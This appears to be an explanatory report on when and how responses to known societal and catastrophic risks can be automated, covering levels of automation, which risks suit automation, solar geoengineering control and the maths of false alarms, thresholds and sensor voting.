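# Automating the response to known societal and catastrophic risks: design principles and the limits of full automation

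## What it means to automate the response to a risk

Automated mitigation means using machines to act against a danger, not only to detect it, forecast it or warn people about it. For example, stock exchanges use software that halts trading when prices fall suddenly, and electricity companies use relays that cut off some customers to keep the rest of a grid running. More recently, people have begun using AI systems to find and repair flaws in software. Engineers have been working out how to divide tasks between people and machines since at least the 1970s, and most of their vocabulary also applies to automated mitigation.

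A home fire sprinkler shows the parts of an automated response in a simple form. According to *The Truth About Home Fire Sprinklers* (2024), a fact sheet from the US National Fire Protection Association, a sprinkler head typically opens between 135°F and 165°F (57–74°C). That temperature is its trigger, the measured condition that starts an automated action. Smoke, steam and the noise of a smoke alarm do not set it off. Each head works independently, and in 85% of the home fires that set sprinklers off, only one head opened. A smoke alarm in the same room may well detect the fire earlier, but it only makes a noise, and any response depends on whoever hears it.

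Responding to a fire involves detecting it, deciding what to do, putting water on it, and later getting the building back to normal. A sprinkler handles the detection and the action. Engineers made the decision years earlier, when they settled that high heat at the ceiling would count as a fire and that the response would be water. The sprinkler does not handle the recovery. A standard head keeps spraying after the fire is out until somebody closes a valve, and then somebody has to replace the head and dry the carpet. Normal service also has to be restored after larger systems respond. A halted market has to reopen, and customers without power need it back.

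Sprinklers usually work, but not always. NFPA Journal (2022) reports about 51,000 structure fires a year in US buildings with sprinklers from 2015 to 2019. The sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to activate them and controlled the fire in 96% of the cases where they operated, so they controlled about 88% of the fires that were large enough. For homes alone, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* puts the share that operated at 95%. NFPA also puts the risk of dying in a reported home fire 89% lower where sprinklers are present, although other differences between homes with and without sprinklers may explain some of that gap.

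A mitigation is any action that reduces the probability or size of a harm. Spraying water on a fire is a mitigation, but sounding a fire alarm is not, although it may prompt one. In automated mitigation, a machine carries out at least the last step, the action itself. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defined automation slightly differently in its 2003 design standard, as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. That definition is a bit too narrow for emergencies because it excludes devices such as airbags, whose job no person ever did.

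### Four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to break down such systems. It distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. The sprinkler's "detecting" combines the first two, but in most systems one can fail while the other works. For example, a camera can deliver a clear picture to a program that misreads it. The model has no separate stage for restoring normal service, which is better seen as a second pass through all four functions, since someone must check whether the danger is over, judge what that means, choose how to restart, and do it.

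Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a system can be fully automatic at one stage and fully manual at the next. For example, the US safety standard described in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) will require both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. Under the standard, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at up to 62 mph, must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and must brake by itself at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and up to 45 mph when one with a pedestrian is. The warning and the braking may well use the same sensors and the same estimate of when the car will hit something, but a warning leaves the driver to brake, while automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself.

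| System | Acquires information | Analyses it | Selects an action | Carries it out | Restores normal service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Forward collision warning | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Gas extinguisher system with a hand-pulled release | Person | Person | Person | Machine | Person |
| Fire sprinkler | Machine | Machine | Machine, by a choice fixed in advance | Machine | Person |
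| Automatic emergency braking | Machine | Machine | Machine, by a choice fixed in advance | Machine | Person |

The split matters because the harm a mistake does depends on what follows it. When a program mistakes the shadow of an overpass for an obstacle, the driver hears a needless beep if the program only triggers a warning, but the vehicle slows down hard if it controls the brakes. Truck drivers have reported such braking to US regulators, with overpass shadows and roadside guardrails among the causes, according to *NHTSA*, an article on the braking rule in the trucking magazine Land Line. The article also mentions an investigation, opened in 2023, into 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a complete stop in the travel lane.

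Those trucks illustrate most of the remaining basic terms. A false alarm is a trigger that fires when the threat is absent, as with the shadow. A miss is a real threat that does not fire the trigger. For example, a smouldering sofa can fill a bedroom with smoke long before the ceiling gets hot enough to open a sprinkler. A safe state is a condition that people or machines can put a system into at once, and then leave it in, without causing serious harm. A stopped truck is in a safe state if it is parked in a depot, but not if it is standing on a motorway. An override is a person's power to stop or reverse an automated action. Under the FAA's standard, automation should always let the user override it unless there is not enough time for the user to decide.

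### Ten levels, and what full automation means

A single ten-level scale preceded the four stages. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and it became the most widely cited scale in the field. The FAA's standard includes a plain-language version. At level one, the machine offers no assistance. At levels two to four, it offers a full set of possible actions, then a short selection, then a single suggestion. At level five, it carries out the action once a person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the machine carries it out. From level seven upwards, the machine acts first. At level seven it then informs the person, at level eight it does so only if asked, and at level nine only if the system's own logic calls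 for it. At level ten, it acts with no human involvement.

For responding to risks, the step from level five to level six matters most, because a level-six system can act when the operator is absent. Level five keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens, so the system does nothing if nobody is there to approve. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This describes level six, and any higher level where someone is actually watching and can override the system.

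A response can be called fully automated if it needs no human decision between the first signal and the completed action. People still write the rules beforehand. A system with an override can qualify, because it can complete the action without anyone using the override. This includes systems with a veto window, although some people may think of a veto as human control. A system that runs by itself only after an official telephones to start it does not qualify. The definition doesn't cover what happens after the action, so a fully automated response can leave people with a long manual clean-up.

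The ladder is limited because it gives a whole system one number. The smoke alarm and the hand-pulled gas extinguisher are both partly automated, but the machine does opposite halves of the work in each, and a single rung can't capture that difference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and a colleague dealt with this by applying a range of levels within each stage, which partly repaired Sheridan's own scale. According to Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

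Shneiderman goes further, arguing that any one-dimensional scale tacitly assumes that more automation must mean less human control. He thinks the four stages still make this assumption, and proposes separate axes for automation and human control. A modern camera scores high on both because it is highly automated and yet its owner feels in charge of it. This seems right for things that people operate, but it helps less with emergencies, as Shneiderman grants. He classes airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons as high in automation and low in human control because there is no time for anyone to step in. Many responses to risk are like this. Any control people have over such systems comes from designing and testing them beforehand, and from monitoring them in use and refining them afterwards. How well people supervise a machine while it is running is a separate question, on which there is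 a good deal of evidence.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

The ten levels also leave out how much the designers decided in advance, because they describe only whether a person takes part at the time. A sprinkler is at level ten, and so would be an AI system that controlled a whole building and had permission to do whatever it calculated would save the most lives. It therefore helps to separate three kinds of machine responder.

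A fixed rule ties a measured condition to a set action. A sprinkler's makers decide in advance that heat will trigger it, how hot it must get, and what it will do. Whether it opens depends only on the temperature, so anyone can look up the rating and predict its response. However, the designers can't guarantee that a high reading will always indicate a fire. A sprinkler head mounted too close to a heater may follow its rule exactly and open when nothing is burning.

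A learned classifier can replace the written condition while the action stays fixed. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, and a learned one learns how to sort them from examples instead of following a written rule. Camera-based emergency braking commonly works this way. The software sorts patterns of light into pedestrians, vehicles and everything else, and the car brakes if a collision looks imminent and the driver has not braked. The action is as fixed as the sprinkler's, since braking is all the system can do. But the boundary between "pedestrian" and "shadow" comes from the training examples, not from a specification, and engineers learn where it lies by testing. The designers therefore leave undecided exactly what will trigger the system, especially in conditions unlike those it learned from.

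An AI agent also leaves the action open. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal and a set of tools and works out its own steps, checking the result of each before it takes the next. An agent in charge of a burning building could unlock doors, cut the gas, stop the lifts, start the ventilation fans and call the fire brigade, in any order. Depending on the fire, the fans might clear an escape route or feed the flames. The designers set the goal, tools and permissions, but not what the agent will do with them. Even after testing it on a thousand simulated fires, they would have no list of its possible responses to the next one.

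The only reason to use an agent is that it can choose responses its designers didn't specify, which also makes it hard to check. Fires in ordinary houses probably never justify using one, because water is nearly always a good answer. An agent is more useful for software flaws, since each one may need its own repair, which no designer could have written in advance.

### Identified, societal and catastrophic risks

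A risk is identified when people understand it well enough to describe, before it occurs, how it would cause harm, even if they do not know when it will occur. House fires and influenza outbreaks are examples.

A societal risk is one whose harm falls on many people at once, or spreads between them through something they share, such as a market, a power grid or a water supply. A risk is not societal in this sense merely because it harms many people in total. NFPA estimates that US fire departments responded to about 1.5 million fires in 2022, and those fires killed 3,790 civilians. Fires are a serious public problem, but most are separate events. A sprinkler that opens by mistake in one kitchen doesn't affect the neighbours, whereas everyone in a city loses power if a grid operator's equipment disconnects it by mistake.

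A catastrophic risk could do so much harm that a society would take generations to recover, or would never recover. The usual example is a sufficiently deadly pandemic. No sharp line separates very bad societal risks from catastrophic ones, but the practical difference for automation is how much evidence there is that a protection works. Statisticians can estimate how reliably sprinklers work because tens of thousands of fires test them every year, but no such record exists for a protection against something that has happened once or never.

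Under the FAA's standard, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. But some high-stakes tasks involve little uncertainty. When a car crashes, there is little doubt about what an airbag should do, and few people would want it to wait for a person's approval. Catastrophic risks often combine high stakes with real doubt about the right response, and the case for the rule is much stronger when they do.

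People can know about a risk without knowing how to remedy it. Google Flu Trends, which Shneiderman discusses, was a program meant to predict flu outbreaks so that health officials could assign resources. Its predictions went wrong as search algorithms and people's behaviour changed, and Google withdrew it. But even with correct predictions, officials would still have had to work out where to send resources and what to do there.

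Emergency braking shows the same gap, even though the remedy for rear-end collisions seems obvious: brake in time. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, proposed moving the main deadline for its braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says carmakers had already challenged the standard in court, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology. Carmakers have an interest in saying so, and safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. Most new cars in the United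 States already have some form of automatic braking, and the dispute is about how fast a car can be going, and how dark the road can be, before it stops working.

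## Which risks suit an automated response

Emergency braking is close to an ideal job for a machine, but even it works only up to a certain speed. Responses to most of the risks that worry governments are harder to automate. A machine can respond to a risk only if the risk gives a measurable signal, people know an action that works, and the machine can carry it out. The case for automating the response is stronger when people would respond too late, somebody can undo a wrong action, and those affected accept both the goal and whoever is acting.

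### Six conditions

An automated response needs a signal that an instrument can measure, that distinguishes the threat from harmless events, and that comes early enough to be useful. Heat at the ceiling is a good signal of a house fire because little else in a house gets that hot. Hospital admissions measure an epidemic fairly accurately, but by the time they rise the disease may have been spreading for weeks.

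Automating a response requires a known remedy as well as a good signal. When the frequency of a power grid falls, customers are drawing more power than the generators supply, so disconnecting some customers should help. There is no comparable rule for mass unemployment. Economists disagree about how much retraining, wage subsidies and cash payments help, so an automated response would be based on a guess.

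A machine must also be able to complete the action. Software can stop a trade or refuse an order for DNA, but it can't vaccinate a city, which takes thousands of nurses and the cooperation of residents.

The case for automation is strongest when people don't have time to respond, as with airbags. When they do have time, asking them first does little harm and gives them a chance to catch mistakes. Even then, people can respond too late because they are asleep or have too many cases to handle. A company with ten thousand known software flaws may have weeks to fix each one and still lack the staff to fix them all.

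Any automatic trigger will eventually fire by mistake, so the harder its action is to undo, the more reliable the trigger has to be. An exchange can reopen a halted market, but nobody can take back a missile that has hit a city. An irreversible response can still be acceptable. Nobody can undo an airbag's deployment, and a needless one can injure people, but most drivers accept airbags because they rarely deploy by mistake and do much more good than harm when they deploy correctly.

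Finally, people who install a sprinkler have usually chosen it for their own building, whereas an automated response to a societal risk affects many people who had no part in installing it. They may accept its goal but object to who controls it. Most voters would probably like fewer faked videos before an election, but far fewer would let the government of the day, or a social media company, decide which videos to delete. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, since people tend to evade or switch off systems they resent.

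Even when a risk meets all six conditions, an automated response can go wrong if an adversary adapts to it or if the event is rare. Unlike a fire, a person who knows the trigger can stay just below it, or set it off on purpose so that the response does the damage. If the event has never happened, engineers have no record like the one for sprinklers, only simulations and drills, which rest on assumptions about how the event would go.

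### Nine risks tested

The two tables below apply the conditions to nine risks. The entries are judgements, and some are arguable. The first table covers whether a machine could respond and whether a human response would come too late.

| Risk | Measurable signal? | Known action? | Can a machine carry it out? | Would people be too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling grid frequency | Yes: meters read it continuously | Yes: cutting demand restores the balance | Yes: relays can disconnect customers | Yes: a grid can collapse within seconds |
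| Market crash | Partly: prices are exact, but bad news can justify a fall | Partly: a halt gives traders time to think but doesn't fix the cause | Yes: the exchange's software already handles every order | Often: programs trade faster than people can follow |
| Software flaws | Often: a test can show that an attack works | Often: a repair, though each flaw may need its own | Mostly: software can edit software, but some devices need a visit | Often: there are too many flaws for the staff available |
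| Engineered pandemic | Partly: screening can spot known dangerous DNA but may miss new designs | Partly: refusing an order helps, but a released virus may need a new vaccine | Partly: a machine can refuse an order but can't run a vaccination campaign | Rarely: an order can wait a day, and an outbreak takes weeks to grow |
| Asteroid | Yes: telescopes can track its orbit | Partly: NASA shifted a small asteroid in 2022, but nobody has tried a large one | Partly: a spacecraft can steer itself, but people must build and launch it | Usually not: astronomers would probably see a large one years ahead |
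| Nuclear attack | Partly: sensors detect launches but have also raised false alarms | No: retaliation doesn't stop incoming missiles, and interception is unreliable | Yes: a machine could launch missiles | Possibly: leaders may have only minutes |
| Election manipulation | Weak: good fakes resemble real footage, and their effect on votes is hard to measure | Partly: platforms can label or remove fakes, with uncertain effects on beliefs | Partly: software can remove a post but can't rerun an election | Sometimes: a fake can spread the night before the vote |
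| Mass unemployment | Yes, but late: official figures lag behind events | Partly: payments relieve hardship but don't replace the jobs | Partly: computers can pay benefits but can't run a whole economic policy | No: it would probably unfold over months or years |
| Concentration of power | No: no agreed measure marks the point where influence becomes control | Partly: competition law and elections help, with mixed results | No: the remedies need courts and legislatures | Usually not: it tends to build up over years |

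The second table shows whether people could undo a mistake, whether they would accept the response, and whether the two aggravating factors apply. A yes under "Adaptive adversary?" or "Too rare to learn from?" counts against automation.

| Risk | Can people undo a mistake? | Would those affected accept it? | Adaptive adversary? | Too rare to learn from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling grid frequency | Mostly: power returns, but spoiled medicine doesn't recover | Mostly: everyone wants a working grid, though nobody wants to be cut off first | Usually not: saboteurs are the exception | No: grids face disturbances all the time |
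| Market crash | Mostly: trading resumes, but some traders miss a sale they needed | Mostly: traders know the exchange's rules in advance | Yes: traders may rush to sell before an expected halt | Partly: crashes recur, but each is different |
| Software flaws | Often: engineers can restore the old version unless the repair destroyed data | Depends: owners want repairs but may not want an outsider changing their systems | Yes: attackers change their methods | No: researchers find new flaws every day |
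| Engineered pandemic | Partly: a supplier can fill a refused order later, but a quarantine's costs remain | Partly: laboratories may accept screening more readily than the public accepts quarantine | Yes: an attacker can disguise or split an order | Yes: there has been no confirmed case |
| Asteroid | No: a botched deflection could move the impact to another country | Partly: everyone shares the goal but may distrust whoever steers | No: asteroids don't respond to plans | Yes: large impacts are extremely rare |
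| Nuclear attack | No: nobody can reverse a nuclear strike | No: the people it would kill haven't agreed to it | Yes: an enemy can try to fool the sensors | Yes: no two countries have fought a nuclear war with each other |
| Election manipulation | Partly: a platform can restore a post, but perhaps only after the vote | No: parties dispute what is false and who may judge | Yes: campaigners can reword or remake a fake | Partly: elections are frequent, but proof of what changed votes is scarce |
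| Mass unemployment | Partly: governments can stop payments, but recovering them causes hardship | Partly: many people want relief but disagree about who should pay | Somewhat: firms adjust to whatever rules apply | Partly: recessions are common, but mass job losses from AI would be new |
| Concentration of power | Partly: courts can reverse an order, often years later | No: the powerful would resist, and the enforcing system would itself be powerful | Yes: the powerful can change the rules | Partly: history offers many examples, but few involve AI |

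A risk can meet most of the criteria and still be unsuited to an automated response, because one clear failure can outweigh everything else. A nuclear attack leaves very little time to respond, and a machine could certainly launch missiles, but launching them wouldn't stop the ones already on their way. Acceptance can be just as decisive, although it's easily treated as a detail to sort out once the engineering works.

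### Solar geoengineering: a controller without an agreed target

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-understood method imitates the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where the gas would form tiny reflective particles called aerosols. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, global temperatures fell temporarily by roughly 0.5°C.

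Nobody can predict exactly how much cooling a given release would produce. Engineers therefore propose feedback control. Like a thermostat, the controller would repeatedly measure the temperature, compare it with a target and adjust the release. MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith (2014), in *Geoengineering*, were the first to apply an explicit feedback loop of this kind to a climate model that simulates the atmosphere and oceans together. Starting in a simulated 2040, their controller adjusted the amount of sunlight once a year to return the world to its 2020 temperature, and it held the simulated temperature close to that target.

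A review by MacMartin and Kravitz (2019), *The Engineering of Climate Engineering*, gives the yearly rule from later work. In words, it is:

sunlight to block = advance estimate + P × (latest error) + I × (sum of all errors so far)

The error is the measured temperature minus the target, and P and I are fixed numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts. The controller uses the sum to correct errors that persist. If the world is 0.2°C too warm two years in a row, the latest error stays at 0.2°C but the sum grows to 0.4°C, so the controller blocks more sunlight.

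The 2014 study tuned the controller on the same model used to test it, a weakness the paper acknowledges. MacMartin and Kravitz describe a later blind test in a second climate model, where the controller coped with errors of 50% in the assumed sensitivity to sunlight. More advanced simulations adjusted sulphur dioxide at four latitudes every year and held steady the average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. But all of these tests were computer simulations, and a full-scale trial would carry much the same risks as actual deployment.

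Geoengineering meets the technical conditions fairly well. Temperature is measurable, volcanic eruptions show that aerosols in the stratosphere cool the planet, and a machine could calculate the doses, although people would have to design and fly the aircraft.

It is less clear that people would act too late. The climate changes over decades, so governments have time to think. But when the 2014 controller updated every two years instead of every year, the temperature came close to oscillating around the target. *Dynamics of the Coupled Human-Climate System Resulting from Closed-Loop Control* (MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues, 2014) notes that decision-making is one source of such delay, and that delay can cause oscillation if the controller also tries to correct errors quickly. An international committee could still approve every adjustment, but it would probably have to accept slower corrections.

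Mistakes would be slow to undo. The aerosols last for several years, and if the flights stopped, the warming they had offset would return. MacMartin and colleagues also warn that geoengineering could delay cuts in emissions, in which case the world might need it for centuries. After a while, an automated system would have no safe state to switch to.

The biggest problem is choosing the target, which the controller cannot do. Governments have agreed to limit warming to well below 2°C, but that is only an upper limit, and no international body has agreed on a temperature to maintain. A single number would not be enough anyway, because the effects also depend on where and when sunlight is dimmed. In the 2014 model, restoring Arctic sea ice to its pre-industrial extent took about 2.5% less sunlight if the dimming was uniform, but only 0.5% if it was concentrated in the best places and seasons.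 However, dimming only the Arctic could disrupt tropical rainfall, so the plan would need some matching dimming in the southern hemisphere. A country with thawing permafrost and a country that depends on tropical rain might well want different settings, and according to the paper, unequal regional outcomes could even lead to conflict.

*On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) says the objectives of climate engineering are formulated "rather vaguely". *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) separates the outer problem of choosing the best target from an inner loop that injects aerosols to reach it. It suggests solving the outer problem by optimisation too, perhaps with a penalty on the amount of intervention. Such a penalty would favour targets that need less intervention, but somebody would still have to decide how much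 weight to give each region's rainfall. A machine could reasonably calculate each year's dose, but governments should choose the target, and the controller can't work until they do.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Some parts of a risk may meet the conditions even if the risk as a whole does not. No machine can handle an engineered pandemic from beginning to end, but software can refuse a suspicious DNA order, and the supplier can fill it the next day if the refusal was a mistake.

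*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to harm into five stages: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most safety work tries to control the development or spread of AI, which becomes harder as costs fall. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore focus on how society can respond once a capability is widely available, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the damage.

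One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into giving up passwords. A company can avoid some attacks by hiding its staff's contact details. It can defend itself by using software that warns staff about suspicious emails and by letting very few people open its most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the company's servers make the stolen material less useful.

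The paper then gives three larger examples. To counter election manipulation, governments can criminalise interference and platforms can require proof that account holders are human (avoid), detection tools can find AI-generated content (defend), and in extreme cases officials can rerun the vote (remedy). Several countries, including Germany and Malawi, have rerun elections. A machine could check accounts and label fakes, but only people could legitimately order a new election.

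More of the response to terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure can be automated. International agreements might deter some attackers, AI can help find and repair flaws before other attackers exploit them, and backup power can keep hospitals running. Generators that start by themselves fully automate this last measure without AI.

The third example is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, as institutions hand over decisions because the AI systems seem efficient. The proposed measures include restricting automation in high-stakes work, requiring a human in the loop, and removing harmful AI systems from important roles. Nearly all of these measures return decisions to people, so automating them would partly defeat their purpose. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples as aids to brainstorming and do not claim that any particular measure works.

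### Tools that act and tools that inform

Many proposals for using AI against large risks go no further than informing people. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) illustrates this. It surveys AI applications that could reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, and groups them into three clusters.

The epistemic cluster, which includes forecasting, fact-checking and help with moral philosophy, helps people understand what is coming but does not act on dangers directly. The coordination cluster helps groups reach agreements they would all prefer. An AI negotiator could suggest a deal and an AI inspector could report a breach, but people would still sign the deal and respond to the breach. Forethought suggests, however, that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions themselves.

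The last cluster targets particular risks through automated research on AI safety, better information security, and monitoring for dangerous pathogens. Here the same tool can either inform people or automate mitigation. For example, a DNA screening program only informs if it flags a suspicious order for an employee, but it automates mitigation if it refuses the order. Monitoring for outbreaks gives people early warning but doesn't contain the disease.

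Tools that only inform may still be very valuable, and Forethought's main argument for them is timing. If an AI system that helps stop new viruses arrives a few months before one that helps design them, those months could matter a great deal. Forethought advises people in the field to look for tasks that are worth scaling up, self-contained with clear inputs and outputs, and within reach of AI. This is sensible advice for people automating their own work, as Forethought intended, but it would be a poor test for automated responses to danger because it leaves out whether anyone can undo a mistake or has agreed to the action. For example, launching missiles on a radar warning is a self-contained task with clear inputs and outputs, but a mistaken launch can't be undone.

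Some tools are even less directly tied to action. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how well a country could withstand AI-related attacks, using indicators such as how quickly organisations install software patches and how large the medical stockpiles are. They applied this to Australia and found room for improvement, including in its stockpiling for health emergencies, but without an agreed baseline they couldn't easily judge whether the country was resilient enough. A minister could use such an assessment to decide what to fund, but no particular result would trigger any action.

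### What 272 experts expect

Mass unemployment and concentration of power rate poorly in the tables, and experts on AI risk don't expect ordinary precautions to deal with them either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees everyone's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

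For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

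Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, three at 12% (dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power). Every risk still had at least a 5% chance. The improvement varied, with dangerous capabilities falling from 21.5% to 12%, centralisation of power from 18% to 11%, and reckless competition between AI developers or states from 16.6% to 7%.

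These numbers average the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as real-world frequencies. The study's 95% interval for centralisation of power under business as usual, 12.1% to 24.8%, reflects variation among the experts and doesn't account for a mistake that most of them share. The estimates are probably biased somewhat towards alarm, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Only 34 of the panel claimed expertise in environmental harm, so the 12% figure rests on few opinions.

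The threshold matters even more. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, far short of a catastrophe that takes generations to repair. Forecasters in tournaments have estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030 of much worse events, such as the deaths of 800 million people, so both sets of figures could be about right.

The study can show which risks informed people worry about most and where they expect modest efforts to leave a lot of danger. It can't show what those efforts should be. The survey didn't define the pragmatic mitigations in any detail, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies, and it had no questions about which measures would work or which ones a machine could carry out. Some risks may also show larger falls only because they started higher.

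In their written reasons, several experts traced the persistent risks to economic and political structures, such as the advantage that companies developing AI have in capturing its benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards on AI models can't solve these problems, which need competition policy, labour protections and governance instead.

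## Deciding when to act: false alarms, misses and thresholds

Even when a risk meets every condition for an automated response, someone has to set the threshold, which is how strong the signal must be before the machine acts. A sprinkler that opened at 45°C would catch some fires earlier, but it might also soak an attic on a hot day. One that opened at 150°C would rarely go off by mistake, but a fire could do a lot of damage before the head got that hot. Lowering a threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, because a small fire and a hot attic can produce the same reading. To reduce both at once, engineers need a better signal.

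### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Suppose a system makes a million checks, and one in 10,000 involves a real threat. The system detects 99% of threats and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless checks. It catches 99 of the 100 real threats, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless checks. Only 99 of its approximately 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

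The chance that an alarm is real depends partly on how common threats are. Many people would guess 99%, but that is the chance that a threat triggers an alarm. If one check in 100 involved a threat, about 91% of the same system's alarms would be real.

The next table shows what might happen if the designers moved the threshold. The rates are illustrative, and the middle row is the original example.

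| Threshold | Threats caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| High | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches nine more threats and adds 900 false alarms. Moving from medium to low catches about one more and adds 9,000 false alarms. Either move could be worthwhile, depending on how the harm from a missed threat compares with the harm from a needless action.

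### When a machine should act without waiting

An alarm that is probably false can still justify immediate action. A driver who thought there was a 9% chance of a child running out from behind a parked van would slow down without waiting to be sure.

Suppose the choice is between letting a machine act at once and having a person check the alarm first. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, C the harm from a wrong action, and D the extra harm that the delay causes if the threat is real. Assume for now that the reviewer costs nothing and never makes a mistake.

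If the machine acts at once, it does needless harm only when the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C. If it waits, the reviewer prevents every needless action, but real threats do extra harm in the meantime, so the expected cost is qD. Acting at once is therefore better when:

qD > (1 − q)C

Dividing both sides by qC gives D/C > (1 − q)/q. The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for each real one. In the example, there are 1,000 false alarms and 99 real ones, so D must exceed about ten times C. D would have to exceed about 100 times C at the low threshold, but would only need to be slightly larger than C at the high threshold.

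The relevant harm is the harm from delay, which can be much smaller than the total harm at stake. A threat to thousands of lives doesn't justify skipping a ten-minute check if those ten minutes make no difference. A wrong action also does less harm if people can reverse it quickly. For example, a bank's software can freeze a suspicious payment at once and let an employee decide whether to cancel it.

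The rule is hard to apply to a threat that has rarely or never occurred, because q is then largely a guess. C and D also tend to fall on different people, so whoever sets the threshold is partly deciding whose losses matter more.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers dismiss some real alarms and approve some false ones. Let s be the share of real alarms that the reviewer approves, f the share of false alarms that the reviewer approves, and L the extra harm if nobody ever acts on a real threat. Acting at once is then better when:

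q[sD + (1 − s)L] > (1 − q)(1 − f)C

Both changes favour the machine. Waiting becomes more costly because some threats get through, and it prevents fewer needless actions.

For example, suppose that D is 2C and L is 100C for the same 1,099 alarms. Acting on every alarm does 1,000C of harm, because 1,000 of the actions are needless. Waiting for a perfect reviewer does only 198C, so the machine should wait. But suppose the reviewer judges 90% of real alarms and 90% of false ones correctly. Waiting then does about 990C of harm from the ten or so real threats that the reviewer dismisses, 178C from the delay in handling the others, and 100C from the false alarms that the reviewer approves. The total is 1,268C, so the machine should act at once, even though the delay itself does little harm. If L were only 20C, the total would be 476C, and waiting would be the better choice even with this reviewer.

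Assuming that a reviewer is 90% accurate may also be optimistic. A reviewer who sees ten false alarms for every real one may start dismissing every alarm, so reviewers could be less accurate in daily work than in a short test.

### Sensor voting

Designers can often make alarms more trustworthy without a reviewer by adding sensors. With two-out-of-three voting, the machine acts only if at least two of three sensors detect the threat. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of threats and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless checks, and the sensors err independently. Both sensors in any one pair then give a false alarm on one in a million harmless checks (0.001 × 0.001). There are three possible pairs, so the system's false-alarm rate is about three in a million. By the same calculation, the system misses about 0.03% of threats.

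| Machine acts if | Threats missed | False alarms, as a share of harmless checks |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports a threat | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two sensors do | 2% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

With two sensors, designers can reduce either false alarms or misses, but a third lets them reduce both. In the example with one threat per 10,000 checks, two-out-of-three voting raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to 97%.

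That figure depends heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. A single fault can make sensors that share a power supply, a cable or a piece of software all go wrong at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each sensor's errors came from faults that affected all three, the false-alarm rate would be about 100 in a million instead of three, and only about half of the alarms would be real. Even imperfect voting is usually better than relying on one sensor, as the flight software did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

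### Failure to act and spurious action

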